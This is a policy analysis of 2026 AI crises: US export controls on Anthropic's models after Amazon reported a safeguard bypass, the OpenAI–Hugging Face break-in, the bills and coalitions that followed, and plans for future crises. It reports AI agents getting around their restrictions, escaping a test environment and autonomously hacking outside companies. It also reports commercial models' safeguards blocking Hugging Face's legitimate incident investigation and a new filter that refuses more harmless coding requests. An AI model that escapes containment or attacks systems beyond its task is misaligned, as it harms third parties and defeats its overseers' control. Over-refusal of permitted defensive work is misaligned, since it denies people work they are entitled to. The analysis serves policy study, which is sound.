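| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | News reports |

The 90 minutes would have ended at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Officials must have let the deadline pass while the calls went on, or the deadline was less firm than Anthropic understood.

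Officials said they had tried for a long time to avoid the controls. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had proof of a danger. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, and Bessent told him during one of them that he was making a "bad decision" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused and put a consumer product ahead of safety. One official told Politico that they had been "begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

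People on Anthropic's side say the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat and was given no details at the time. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw Fable. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards, not a general way around them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

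The two accounts differ less than the anger on both sides suggests. Officials wanted the models offline that day, and Amodei would not agree to it that day. The accounts still conflict on when the officials started asking and whether his answer amounted to "no" or "not yet".

The published evidence on how serious the weakness was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, and even its own small Haiku 4.5 could. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Officials did not say what the NSA had found, and they may also have had other worries. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said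 that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it during the talks.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement covered many of Anthropic's employees. The company could not check the nationality of its users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

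### Eighteen days

Many more people joined the argument once the models were offline. Nearly 80 security executives and researchers signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued. Foreign governments also complained. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and that the EU lost it days later. None of them could say anything on June 12, because the decision took about a day and nobody had told them about it.

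Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Lau and colleagues report that the White House at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its leading models. Security experts doubted that any developer could promise this. On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 American companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew all the controls, though Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable was back on sale the next day.

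In return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter against the method Amazon had reported. The filter blocks that method more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests the company had another motive to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would have worried about a government that could turn off its products.

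Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the usual name for ways around a model's safeguards. It scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

A shared scale would have given people something definite to argue about on June 12. According to SecurityBrief UK, the draft scale rates a method as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources they need. Amazon's finding would have scored low if Anthropic's tests were right. The principle is sensible, but Anthropic made the same argument by phone that Friday and lost, and a developer that helps write the scale has an obvious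 interest in low scores.

The drafting partners are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing. Anthropic has published an early version and invited outside comments, but the companies that had worked together since April wrote the first text. Of the events described here, this drafting best fits the claim about coalitions organized beforehand, although it has no short deadline. The day before the controls ended, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases would concentrate power over AI in a few companies and agencies. The makeup of the drafting group gives that warning some support.

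### The missing playbook

Critics of the episode mostly blamed a lack of preparation in Washington. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* traces the problem to January 2025, when Trump cancelled a Biden-era order under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety test results. The administration then spent more than a year opposing such oversight. When it faced its first real scare over a released model, it had a ten-day-old voluntary framework and no agreed process for deciding whether to remove a model.

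Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a related complaint, calling export control the government's fastest and least accountable tool. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all of them.

The criticism is mostly right, but "no playbook" is slightly too simple. Officials had a power they could use in an afternoon, and some had thought about using it, but they had no way to decide whether a particular weakness was serious enough to justify it. An agency in that position tends to rely on whoever brings the evidence and on how much it trusts the company, and by June many officials did not trust Anthropic. Sacks insisted that the Pentagon dispute played no part in the decision, but Hegseth celebrated the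 export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

The officials had some reason to act quickly. If they were right about the danger, waiting for a perfect procedure would have been irresponsible, because the model was on public sale and each day's delay gave attackers another day to use it. One official told Axios that Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That aim makes sense whether or not Amazon's finding was unusual. But it is hard to reconcile with a letter that let any American company keep using the model, or with cutting off allies who were using Mythos to repair their own systems.

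Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of leading models, but that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. He said the June decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and denied that it was based on a phone call. When a member asked whether he could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

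### Access and authority

In June, the letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent and an hour and a half after the call to Anthropic. The government set the deadline and could have moved it. In that time, only people already in touch with senior officials could influence the decision. Amazon and the five unnamed companies had that access.

But a coalition needs shared aims as well as access. Amazon had little to gain from the shutdown, because it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Jassy's remark about all developers' models suggests that he was worried about models in general rather than planning to remove one product. Amazon affected what officials knew and when, but it is not clear that anybody outside the government wanted what officials then did.

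Anthropic also had government contacts, but they did not protect it. From about late April it had worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as they developed the approach behind the order that Trump signed on June 2. Amodei spoke to cabinet members three times that Friday. Two days before the letter, he had also published an essay proposing that the government be able to block a dangerous model after tests by an independent body, with protection against political favouritism. House members had circulated a 269-page bill on leading developers earlier that month. Neither proposal could be used on June 12 because both needed Congress to pass a law first, and officials with only hours to act have to rely on powers already in force.

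The officials adopted their own option. The NSA had reportedly wanted it before Amazon said anything, and the Commerce Department could legally impose it with one signature. In the agenda-setter model, the decider needs someone else's proposal, but here the same people proposed and decided. Preparation still saved them time. A department that had never sent an "is informed" letter would have taken longer to write one, and might have settled for something milder. But a well-organized group with a better text and no legal power could not have done the same, however much time it had.

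The controls lasted 18 days, which provided a rough version of the sixty-day test. With more time and more people involved, the same officials and the same company looked at the same weakness and settled on a better filter and a set of promises, which suggests the hurry did affect the decision. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic negotiated with its two best products switched off, and it might have offered less if they had stayed on sale. The Pentagon dispute, by contrast, looks the same after nine months as it did after three days.

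The government's influence has outlasted the controls. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved American organizations. OpenAI agreed, though it had not planned any such limit and Altman told staff that this was not how the company preferred to release a model. Officials did not need to send a letter or set a deadline, because OpenAI had just seen what they could do to Anthropic.

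## The response to the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In June, officials took about a day to act against Anthropic over a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found by testing a model. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and the White House said little except that Michael Kratsios, its science chief, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By the end of July, however, members of Congress had introduced three bills on the most advanced models, and Nvidia had launched an industry alliance. More than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed a petition, and over 40 campaign groups had written to Congress.

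Those responding to the break-in faced no deadline. Hugging Face had stopped the attack before it told the public, so nothing would get worse on a set date if Congress did nothing. In Hermann's terms, the break-in was a surprise that left time to respond, which makes it a weak test of the claim about short deadlines. It is more useful for studying whether the people who act first after a shock already had contacts and drafts, and what they gain by acting first.

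### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models left their test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

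Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not yet know whose it was. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the models involved were its own. In their policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe the intrusion as the first publicly verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", the usual term for an AI incident that is serious enough to reveal a larger danger but is not itself catastrophic.

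Accounts differ on when OpenAI realized what had happened. Several people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs on the weekend of July 18 and 19, and that the two companies first communicated on or around July 20 (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

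OpenAI gave its own account in a talk at a security conference in August, which Willison (2026) turned into a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to the chronology, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 16, apparently to ask whether it was among those affected. It discovered an attack on its own systems on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that it was the source of the break-in.

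The two versions conflict mainly on the date of the first contact. They agree that OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to recognize its part in it. But according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had seen agents getting around their restrictions in late May, and the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that team had seen. Some people at OpenAI therefore had relevant evidence seven weeks before the company recognized its part in the attack.

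Better contacts between the two companies might have saved a few days, as the wildfire studies would suggest, but not the whole week, because no one could have learned from a phone call on July 16 what OpenAI's own security staff did not yet know.

### Ten days of announcements

Most of the public response came between July 21 and July 31.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | What they already had |
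|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Senator Mark Warner | Introduced the Secure AI Development Act | A bill proposed before OpenAI's announcement |
| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Contacts in the House, but no reported earlier draft |
| July 23 | Six House members | Introduced the FRONTIER Act | A 269-page draft from June |
| July 27 | Nvidia and 36 partners | Launched the Open Secure AI Alliance | A joint letter three days old and several shared security projects |
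| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company staff | Petitioned for the means to slow AI development | Help from existing nonprofits, it seems |
| July 31 | More than 40 groups and ten individuals | Asked Congress to investigate | Established organizations, but no bill |

Warner's bill came fastest because he had proposed it before OpenAI made its announcement that Tuesday. The bill of Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for government testing of the most powerful models. Lau and colleagues list it among four bills on AI and its effects that he introduced in July. After the announcement, Warner spoke to OpenAI employees and said that the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed. The timing was luck, but it would not have helped him if his bill had still been half written.

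### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began with an earlier shock, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement had persuaded her, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The two published a discussion draft on June 4, after what LawAI calls months of intense negotiation. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that a policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

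According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years and given CAISI, the government's testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have had to plan for risks before releasing a model and to report serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft also covered whistleblowers and outside verification bodies, and calls it one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both safety and state laws.

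Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act took up one part of the draft, the oversight of the most advanced models, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), places the bill within the framework of the June draft. The bill had the same six sponsors and the same main ideas, which were written safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors still promised national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

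The FRONTIER Act had no explicit rules for keeping models contained, which is the best evidence that most of its text predates the break-in. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, so a bill written in response would presumably have started with such rules. In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was still trying to add them and asking for advice on how to write them, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He said the bill assumed that companies would do a lot on containment.

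Using an old draft let the sponsors introduce a bill two days after OpenAI's admission, but the bill dealt with the event only in general terms. The comparison of fourteen days with one leaves out this drawback. The gap did little harm because Congress had months to amend the bill. In an emergency law passed within a week, it might have remained.

Advocates who had followed the June draft could also move quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) on July 23, the day the bill was introduced. A group that first saw these ideas that day could hardly have compared the two texts by evening.

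The AI Kill Switch Act is the most likely of the three to have started with the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control, and Lieu presented it as an answer to that problem. Neither Reuters nor Lau and colleagues mention an earlier version.

If Lieu did write the bill in two days, existing contacts helped him more than having a draft ready. Lieu, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, had led a House task force on AI together. In April they had combined more than 20 proposals in a single bill, described in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a release from Lieu's office. Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored another July bill, to let companies share information on AI risks without breaking competition law. Because they already worked together, these members could quickly find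 a co-sponsor from the other party.

### Thirty-seven founders in six days

On Monday, July 27, six days after OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for defending software against attack. The break-in prompted the launch, according to AFP's *Tech giants launch open-source AI security alliance after attack* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Hugging Face and SK Telecom, the South Korean carrier that had lost its access to Mythos in June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

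Nvidia had only six days to recruit 37 organizations, many of them large companies with cautious lawyers, but it could draw on existing relationships. At least seven of the founders had signed the letter defending open weights three days earlier, so somebody had already found the right person to ask at each of them. The Linux Foundation had also run a security programme for years in which competing companies worked on shared software, and the new alliance said it was building on that work.

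Many members also contributed things they had already made. Hugging Face offered a safe file format for storing models, Microsoft a system for finding software flaws, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI a coding agent. Nvidia released a research framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace, and it had probably begun work on this well before July 21. Neither Nvidia nor the Linux Foundation said when recruiting started, so it may have begun before OpenAI's admission, perhaps as part of the work on the letter.

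Joining also committed members to very little. Nvidia's founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, calls the group "a movement" and mentions no charter, governing board, fees or duties for members. Binding security standards would have taken each company weeks to study, and all 37 would have needed longer to agree on them. Nvidia could move fast partly because it put off anything that might have caused an argument.

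### An open model as the hero of the story

The founders could point to a persuasive example. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading American commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

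Nvidia concluded from this that defenders everywhere need open models and that regulators should treat such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It did not mention that GLM 5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company on the US government's trade blacklist. AFP did, and noted that the alliance was entering a fight over whether to restrict Chinese models.

Others had described the event this way before Nvidia did. On July 23 Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open model had helped to defend it. An earlier version of the argument appeared in OpenAI's own admission, which quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret". OpenAI's critics would use this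 argument a week later.

Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and an open one was the quickest to get. One weakness in the argument is that a closed model might have done just as well if Hugging Face had arranged special access beforehand. OpenAI did admit the company to a programme for trusted defenders after the attack. Covino and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which the government ensures that agencies and the operators of essential services can use the strongest models for defence.

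Open-weight models have an advantage in the first hours of an attack because defenders can use them without applying for permission and can keep private data in-house. The Linux Foundation went further and claimed that Hugging Face had managed only because it had access to open models. The episode supports the narrower claim that the defenders had not arranged access to a closed model that would help them, and that an open model made up for that.

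The alliance's account also moved attention from how OpenAI lost control of its models to what tools the victim had. Warner saw the same break-in as a case for government testing, and the campaign groups saw it as a case for binding law. As far as their earlier positions are known, each had wanted that remedy before July, which is how Kingdon expected a policy window to work.

### The staff petition and the watchdogs' letter

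The petition of July 28 drew its signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which compete for the same researchers and customers. The signers wanted Washington to work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that governments could gain time if AI became too powerful to control. They did not call for a pause.

Over a thousand people at rival companies do not usually agree on a text within a week without help. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, congratulates two organizations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, on a letter that appears to be this petition, and calls it a landmark for groups that had been working towards a slowdown for some time. If so, the petition fits the claim about prior organization fairly well, though it is less clear when its organizers wrote the text.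 In 2023, OpenAI's employees collected 700 signatures in a day, but they worked for one company and had a much more personal reason to sign.

Some groups may have had a crisis plan before the break-in. The memo that urges AI groups to keep a crisis checklist was written for an event in early 2026 and published after the break-in. In a note at the top, its author reports hearing from some people that planning based on the memo had been "very helpful" in responding. This praise is second-hand and concerns the author's own idea, and the note does not name the groups or explain what the planning let them do. The note suggests that a few people used a plan in July, but it can't show that the plan changed any result.

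A much wider range of groups signed the letter of July 31, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). They included AI policy groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, as well as Common Cause, Black Voters Matter, several climate organizations and the National Association of Voice Actors. The signatories called on Congress to open an investigation immediately and to consider stronger laws, while leaving states free to go further. They said the new alliance was no substitute for regulation, because a voluntary body cannot force anyone to join or hold anyone to account.

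The letter shows some signs of haste. One garbled sentence about the alliance tells Congress not to draw the conclusion the signers wanted. The signers also left out Anthropic's July 30 disclosure that its models had hacked three companies during tests, although it would have helped their case. The text was probably already settled by then. More than 40 organizations had to approve changes, which makes a broad coalition slow even when its members know one another.

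The letter named none of the bills introduced in the previous ten days. A member of Congress who fully agreed with it would have known to hold an investigation, but not whether to vote for the FRONTIER Act. The civil liberties groups had the same problem in September 2001, when they quickly produced a statement of principles that nobody could put to a vote.

### What the announcements had led to by December

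The bills advanced much more slowly than their sponsors had acted. Subramanyam wanted the committee to revise and vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, and hoped Congress would make progress on escaped models by the end of the year. In early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, still showed the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 17 Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

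By then lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that the process might not be quick. One reason, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), was that President Trump still opposed regulation. There is no sign that Congress had passed any of the three July bills by early December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

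In the autumn of 2008, members of Congress who voted against the bank rescue watched share prices collapse the same afternoon, whereas members who left the FRONTIER Act in committee saw nothing happen. The House did pass one measure on AI incidents in July, a reporting programme for the Pentagon, as part of the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year because members do not want to be blamed for going without one, so a small provision inside it has a much better chance of passing than a separate bill.

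By late October, the Nvidia alliance's list of "inaugural partners" had grown from 37 names to about 120, including Amazon, Intel and Samsung. The growth shows that many companies wanted to be associated with open tools, but not that the alliance had made anyone safer. Some of the tools it advertised predated it. As the alliance had hoped, the government had not banned open models, but the companies' letter had asked for the same thing and officials had other reasons for holding back.

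The clearest echo of the petition was in OpenAI's August report, which referred to "pacing capabilities when needed". OpenAI had also locked away the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. After such an embarrassing failure, it had good reason to do these things even without a petition. The petition had asked the government to act, but the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development to stay ahead of China.

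The people who demanded information did best. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not say when it would release it. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue posted on July 25 that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on July 27. Subramanyam and other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI for more information on August 10.

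OpenAI published its full report on August 26, along with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups. OpenAI had asked them to study only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the public knows about the signs in May mainly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face did not need a coalition to get this far, because being the victim gave it bargaining power. It had its own records of the attack and could publish them whenever it liked, so OpenAI could not keep the break-in secret. OpenAI also had reasons to publish, as it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would have wanted an explanation.

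The other concrete step was a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, which the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI in the last week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 31 the campaign groups had asked Congress to investigate, but a state official who could demand documents without anyone else's vote began an investigation first. There is no evidence that the groups' letter prompted the state investigation.

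### Late arrivals and closed doors

The watchdog groups' letter came after three bills and an alliance, but the ten-day delay made little difference because Congress still had not voted months later. The delay came from the size of the coalition. One member, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had given its own detailed opinion of the FRONTIER Act eight days before it signed the letter on July 31.

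Access to the drafting of the standards mattered more than those ten days. While the campaign groups were writing to Congress, the White House was preparing safety standards for new models under President Trump's June order. By July 27 it had shared a draft with the leading AI companies, presumably including OpenAI, and they were sending back comments. Lau and colleagues found that no draft was public by the end of the month. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, months before any bill introduced in July could have become law.

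The companies knew the officials and had the text, the two advantages that people attribute to organizing beforehand. Public Citizen and its allies had neither. But drafting early would not have given the campaign groups the text, because the White House chose to show it only to developers. The groups might have had more success with CAISI if its director had not left that month after three months in the job.

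Other victims of the same models had almost no part in the argument. The models also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used accounts on several other services. OpenAI said it would contact the owners of those services directly. Hugging Face was a well-known company with a chief executive whom journalists quoted and a policy manager who spoke at Washington events. An unknown firm whose credentials had been stolen in the same way would have had far less chance of taking its grievance to Congress, especially since state reporting laws probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

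## Plans and draft agreements prepared for the next AI crisis

The campaign groups that wrote to Congress after the July break-in had many allies but no bill. The officials who acted against Anthropic in June had no agreed way to decide when to use their legal power. Researchers and advocates have proposed filling such gaps before the next crisis with measures such as draft treaties, checklists for campaign groups, rehearsals for senior officials and better-staffed government offices. Hardly anyone has tried these in a real AI emergency, so the case for them rests mostly on older crises and exercises.

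### Three crises and four conditions

The most ambitious proposals are international. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report, argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to let a treaty restrict companies that it could regulate itself, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models' weights. A crisis could briefly make inaction cost more than cooperation. Whether useful rules then follow depends, they think, on four conditions:

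- framing, meaning whether people see the event as a shared danger or as one company's or country's mistake;
- legitimate authority, meaning whether somebody can decide quickly and others accept the decision;
- existing pathways, such as laws, forums or emergency procedures that are already in place;
- aligned incentives, without which a quick reform does not last.

They looked for these conditions in three crises, which they chose because governments had responded so differently.

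| | Financial crisis, 2008 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A shared failure with causes that experts understood | A global attack aimed at nobody in particular | Disputes over the origin and over whom to blame |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | In Britain, a new national cyber centre | A World Health Organization (WHO) unable to enforce anything |
| Existing pathways | Bank regulators and the G20 | National ones only | International ones that governments mostly bypassed |
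| Incentives | Every major economy suffered at once | Little conflict within Britain | Countries competed for vaccines |
| What followed | Stricter bank rules and a new international board | Reforms in Britain, few international rules | A pandemic agreement with important parts missing or voluntary |

Wilkinson and colleagues argue from these cases that institutions should be built before a crisis. But three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and the report's list of conditions changes. A later version replaces framing and incentives with a clear understanding of the cause and equal harm to all the major powers, and the conclusion adds technical tools as a fifth condition.

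COVID-19 is also a difficult case for those who recommend building institutions early, because governments had already built them. The WHO was more than seventy years old, and its members had binding rules on reporting outbreaks. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that the WHO had no means of enforcement and that governments had already weakened it. If so, having an institution with so little power does not count as preparation, and no international body for AI is even as strong as the WHO was.

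The hardest condition for an AI crisis to meet may be that it harms countries equally. The financial crisis hurt every large economy within weeks. But in July 2026, American models attacked an American company, so Chinese officials had little reason to treat the attack as their own emergency.

Another way a prepared solution can fail is that nobody makes sure people use it, as happened with the WannaCry ransomware attack. Microsoft had released a free patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organizations, including much of Britain's health service, had not installed it. The attack disrupted more than a third of the health service's trusts.

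### A treaty in the drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm times and keep them until a crisis makes them acceptable. Negotiators with only days to act would then have a text to start from. Governments would settle the main obligations, the vocabulary and the outline of enforcement in advance. The text would be modular, so that they could pick the parts that suited the crisis, and existing bodies would do as much of the monitoring as possible. Taking part would be easier because governments could agree on wording without signing or taking on any obligations yet.

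The drafts would include red lines, risks the parties have agreed beforehand not to tolerate. Crossing one would start a set procedure. For example, if somebody used AI to help design a biological weapon, governments would begin reporting the threat to one another.

After parties agree on a red line, somebody still has to decide whether an event has crossed it. In the June dispute over Fable, even with an agreed line, the two sides would have needed a tester they both trusted.

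Wilkinson and colleagues' example of a draft prepared early is the text for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They write that an American-led text was complete years before the agreement and that this made agreement faster. They present the amendment as a success for the ozone layer, but HFCs do the ozone layer almost no harm. Governments wanted to phase down HFCs because the gases warm the climate.

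An early draft gave governments something to bargain over for seven years, but no sudden disaster forced them to finish, which makes the example less relevant to emergencies. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed a phase-down of HFCs in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own draft later that year. By 2015, India, the European Union and a group of island states had proposed rival texts. The final amendment gave India, Pakistan and several oil-producing states four years longer than other developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs. Governments were also amending an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, whereas a draft treaty on AI would lack the Protocol's near-universal membership, regular meetings and fund to help poorer members comply.

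A treaty takes too long to negotiate when a decision is due within days. Even the treaties after Chernobyl took five months. A less prominent suggestion in the report looks more useful for the first days of a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. An organization can adopt such procedures under its existing mandate, without waiting for every government to agree on a treaty.

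### Countries outside the room

People who write drafts in calm times usually leave others out, and those left out may have to live with the result for decades. Poorer countries suffered in the financial crisis but had little influence over the rules that followed, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries excluded from the next round will again have rules imposed on them. They recommend technical help for such countries, regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for investigating incidents. They also see a role for "middle powers" such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which can host talks or cast deciding votes.

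Better preparation would only partly have solved poorer countries' lack of influence in 2008, which arose mainly because richer countries dominated the bodies that wrote the rules. Poorer countries would have had more to say, but still no seat on those bodies. Micronesia could submit the first HFC proposal because the Montreal Protocol let any member propose an amendment. A small country may benefit more from a right to propose than from a training programme.

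The report recommends starting with rapid-response teams from allied countries, which can act quickly because they already trust one another and share intelligence. That makes sense when a model is spreading by the hour, but the first people to handle a problem often set the standard for everyone else, as the Project Glasswing companies may do with their scale for rating jailbreaks. Allied governments could likewise end up writing the world's emergency procedures, even if they only meant to save time.

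### Checklists for campaigners

Advocates have been giving one another similar advice. The memo that urges AI groups to keep a crisis checklist compares the coming moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic came to dominate politics. Its author asked people who expected upheaval within two or three years what they would do when it came. Most had no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

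One proposal is for each organization to write a runbook, a list of specific tasks, for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. The organization then works backwards from those tasks to identify what it would wish it had done before the crisis. Often that is getting to know officials, their staff and their staff's staff.

A plan may fit the wrong crisis. The author expects most groups to guess badly, but thinks an imperfect plan is still better than none. This is probably true of contact lists and a division of labour, which are useful in almost any emergency, but less obviously true of policies. One of the memo's examples is the response to September 11, when the US government turned earlier proposals for intelligence reform into law. The author adds that the government also used its past history to pick an enemy, Iraq, and counts this as a bad result.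 Old plans saved time in both cases, but acting quickly did not help when the target was wrong.

A separate online post on preparing for warning shots sets a tighter schedule. According to the post, the first 48 to 72 hours largely determine whether people see an event as one company's mistake or as a sign of a wider problem. The post recommends a plan for those hours that specifies who will write the public explanation, who will brief officials, which proposal to push and which bad ideas to argue against.

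They attribute the three-day figure to communications research by Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, but it does not appear in either scholar's best-known work. In experiments that Iyengar published in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), people watched television news about problems such as crime and poverty. Stories about a particular person or event generally made viewers more likely to blame individuals, while stories with wider background made them more likely to blame society. Iyengar compared kinds of story and did not test the effect of time since an event. In a 1991 study, Entman compared American coverage of the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner with coverage of the US Navy shooting down an Iranian one. The press presented the first as an atrocity and the second as a tragic technical failure. Both studies are good evidence that framing matters, but neither establishes a three-day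 limit.

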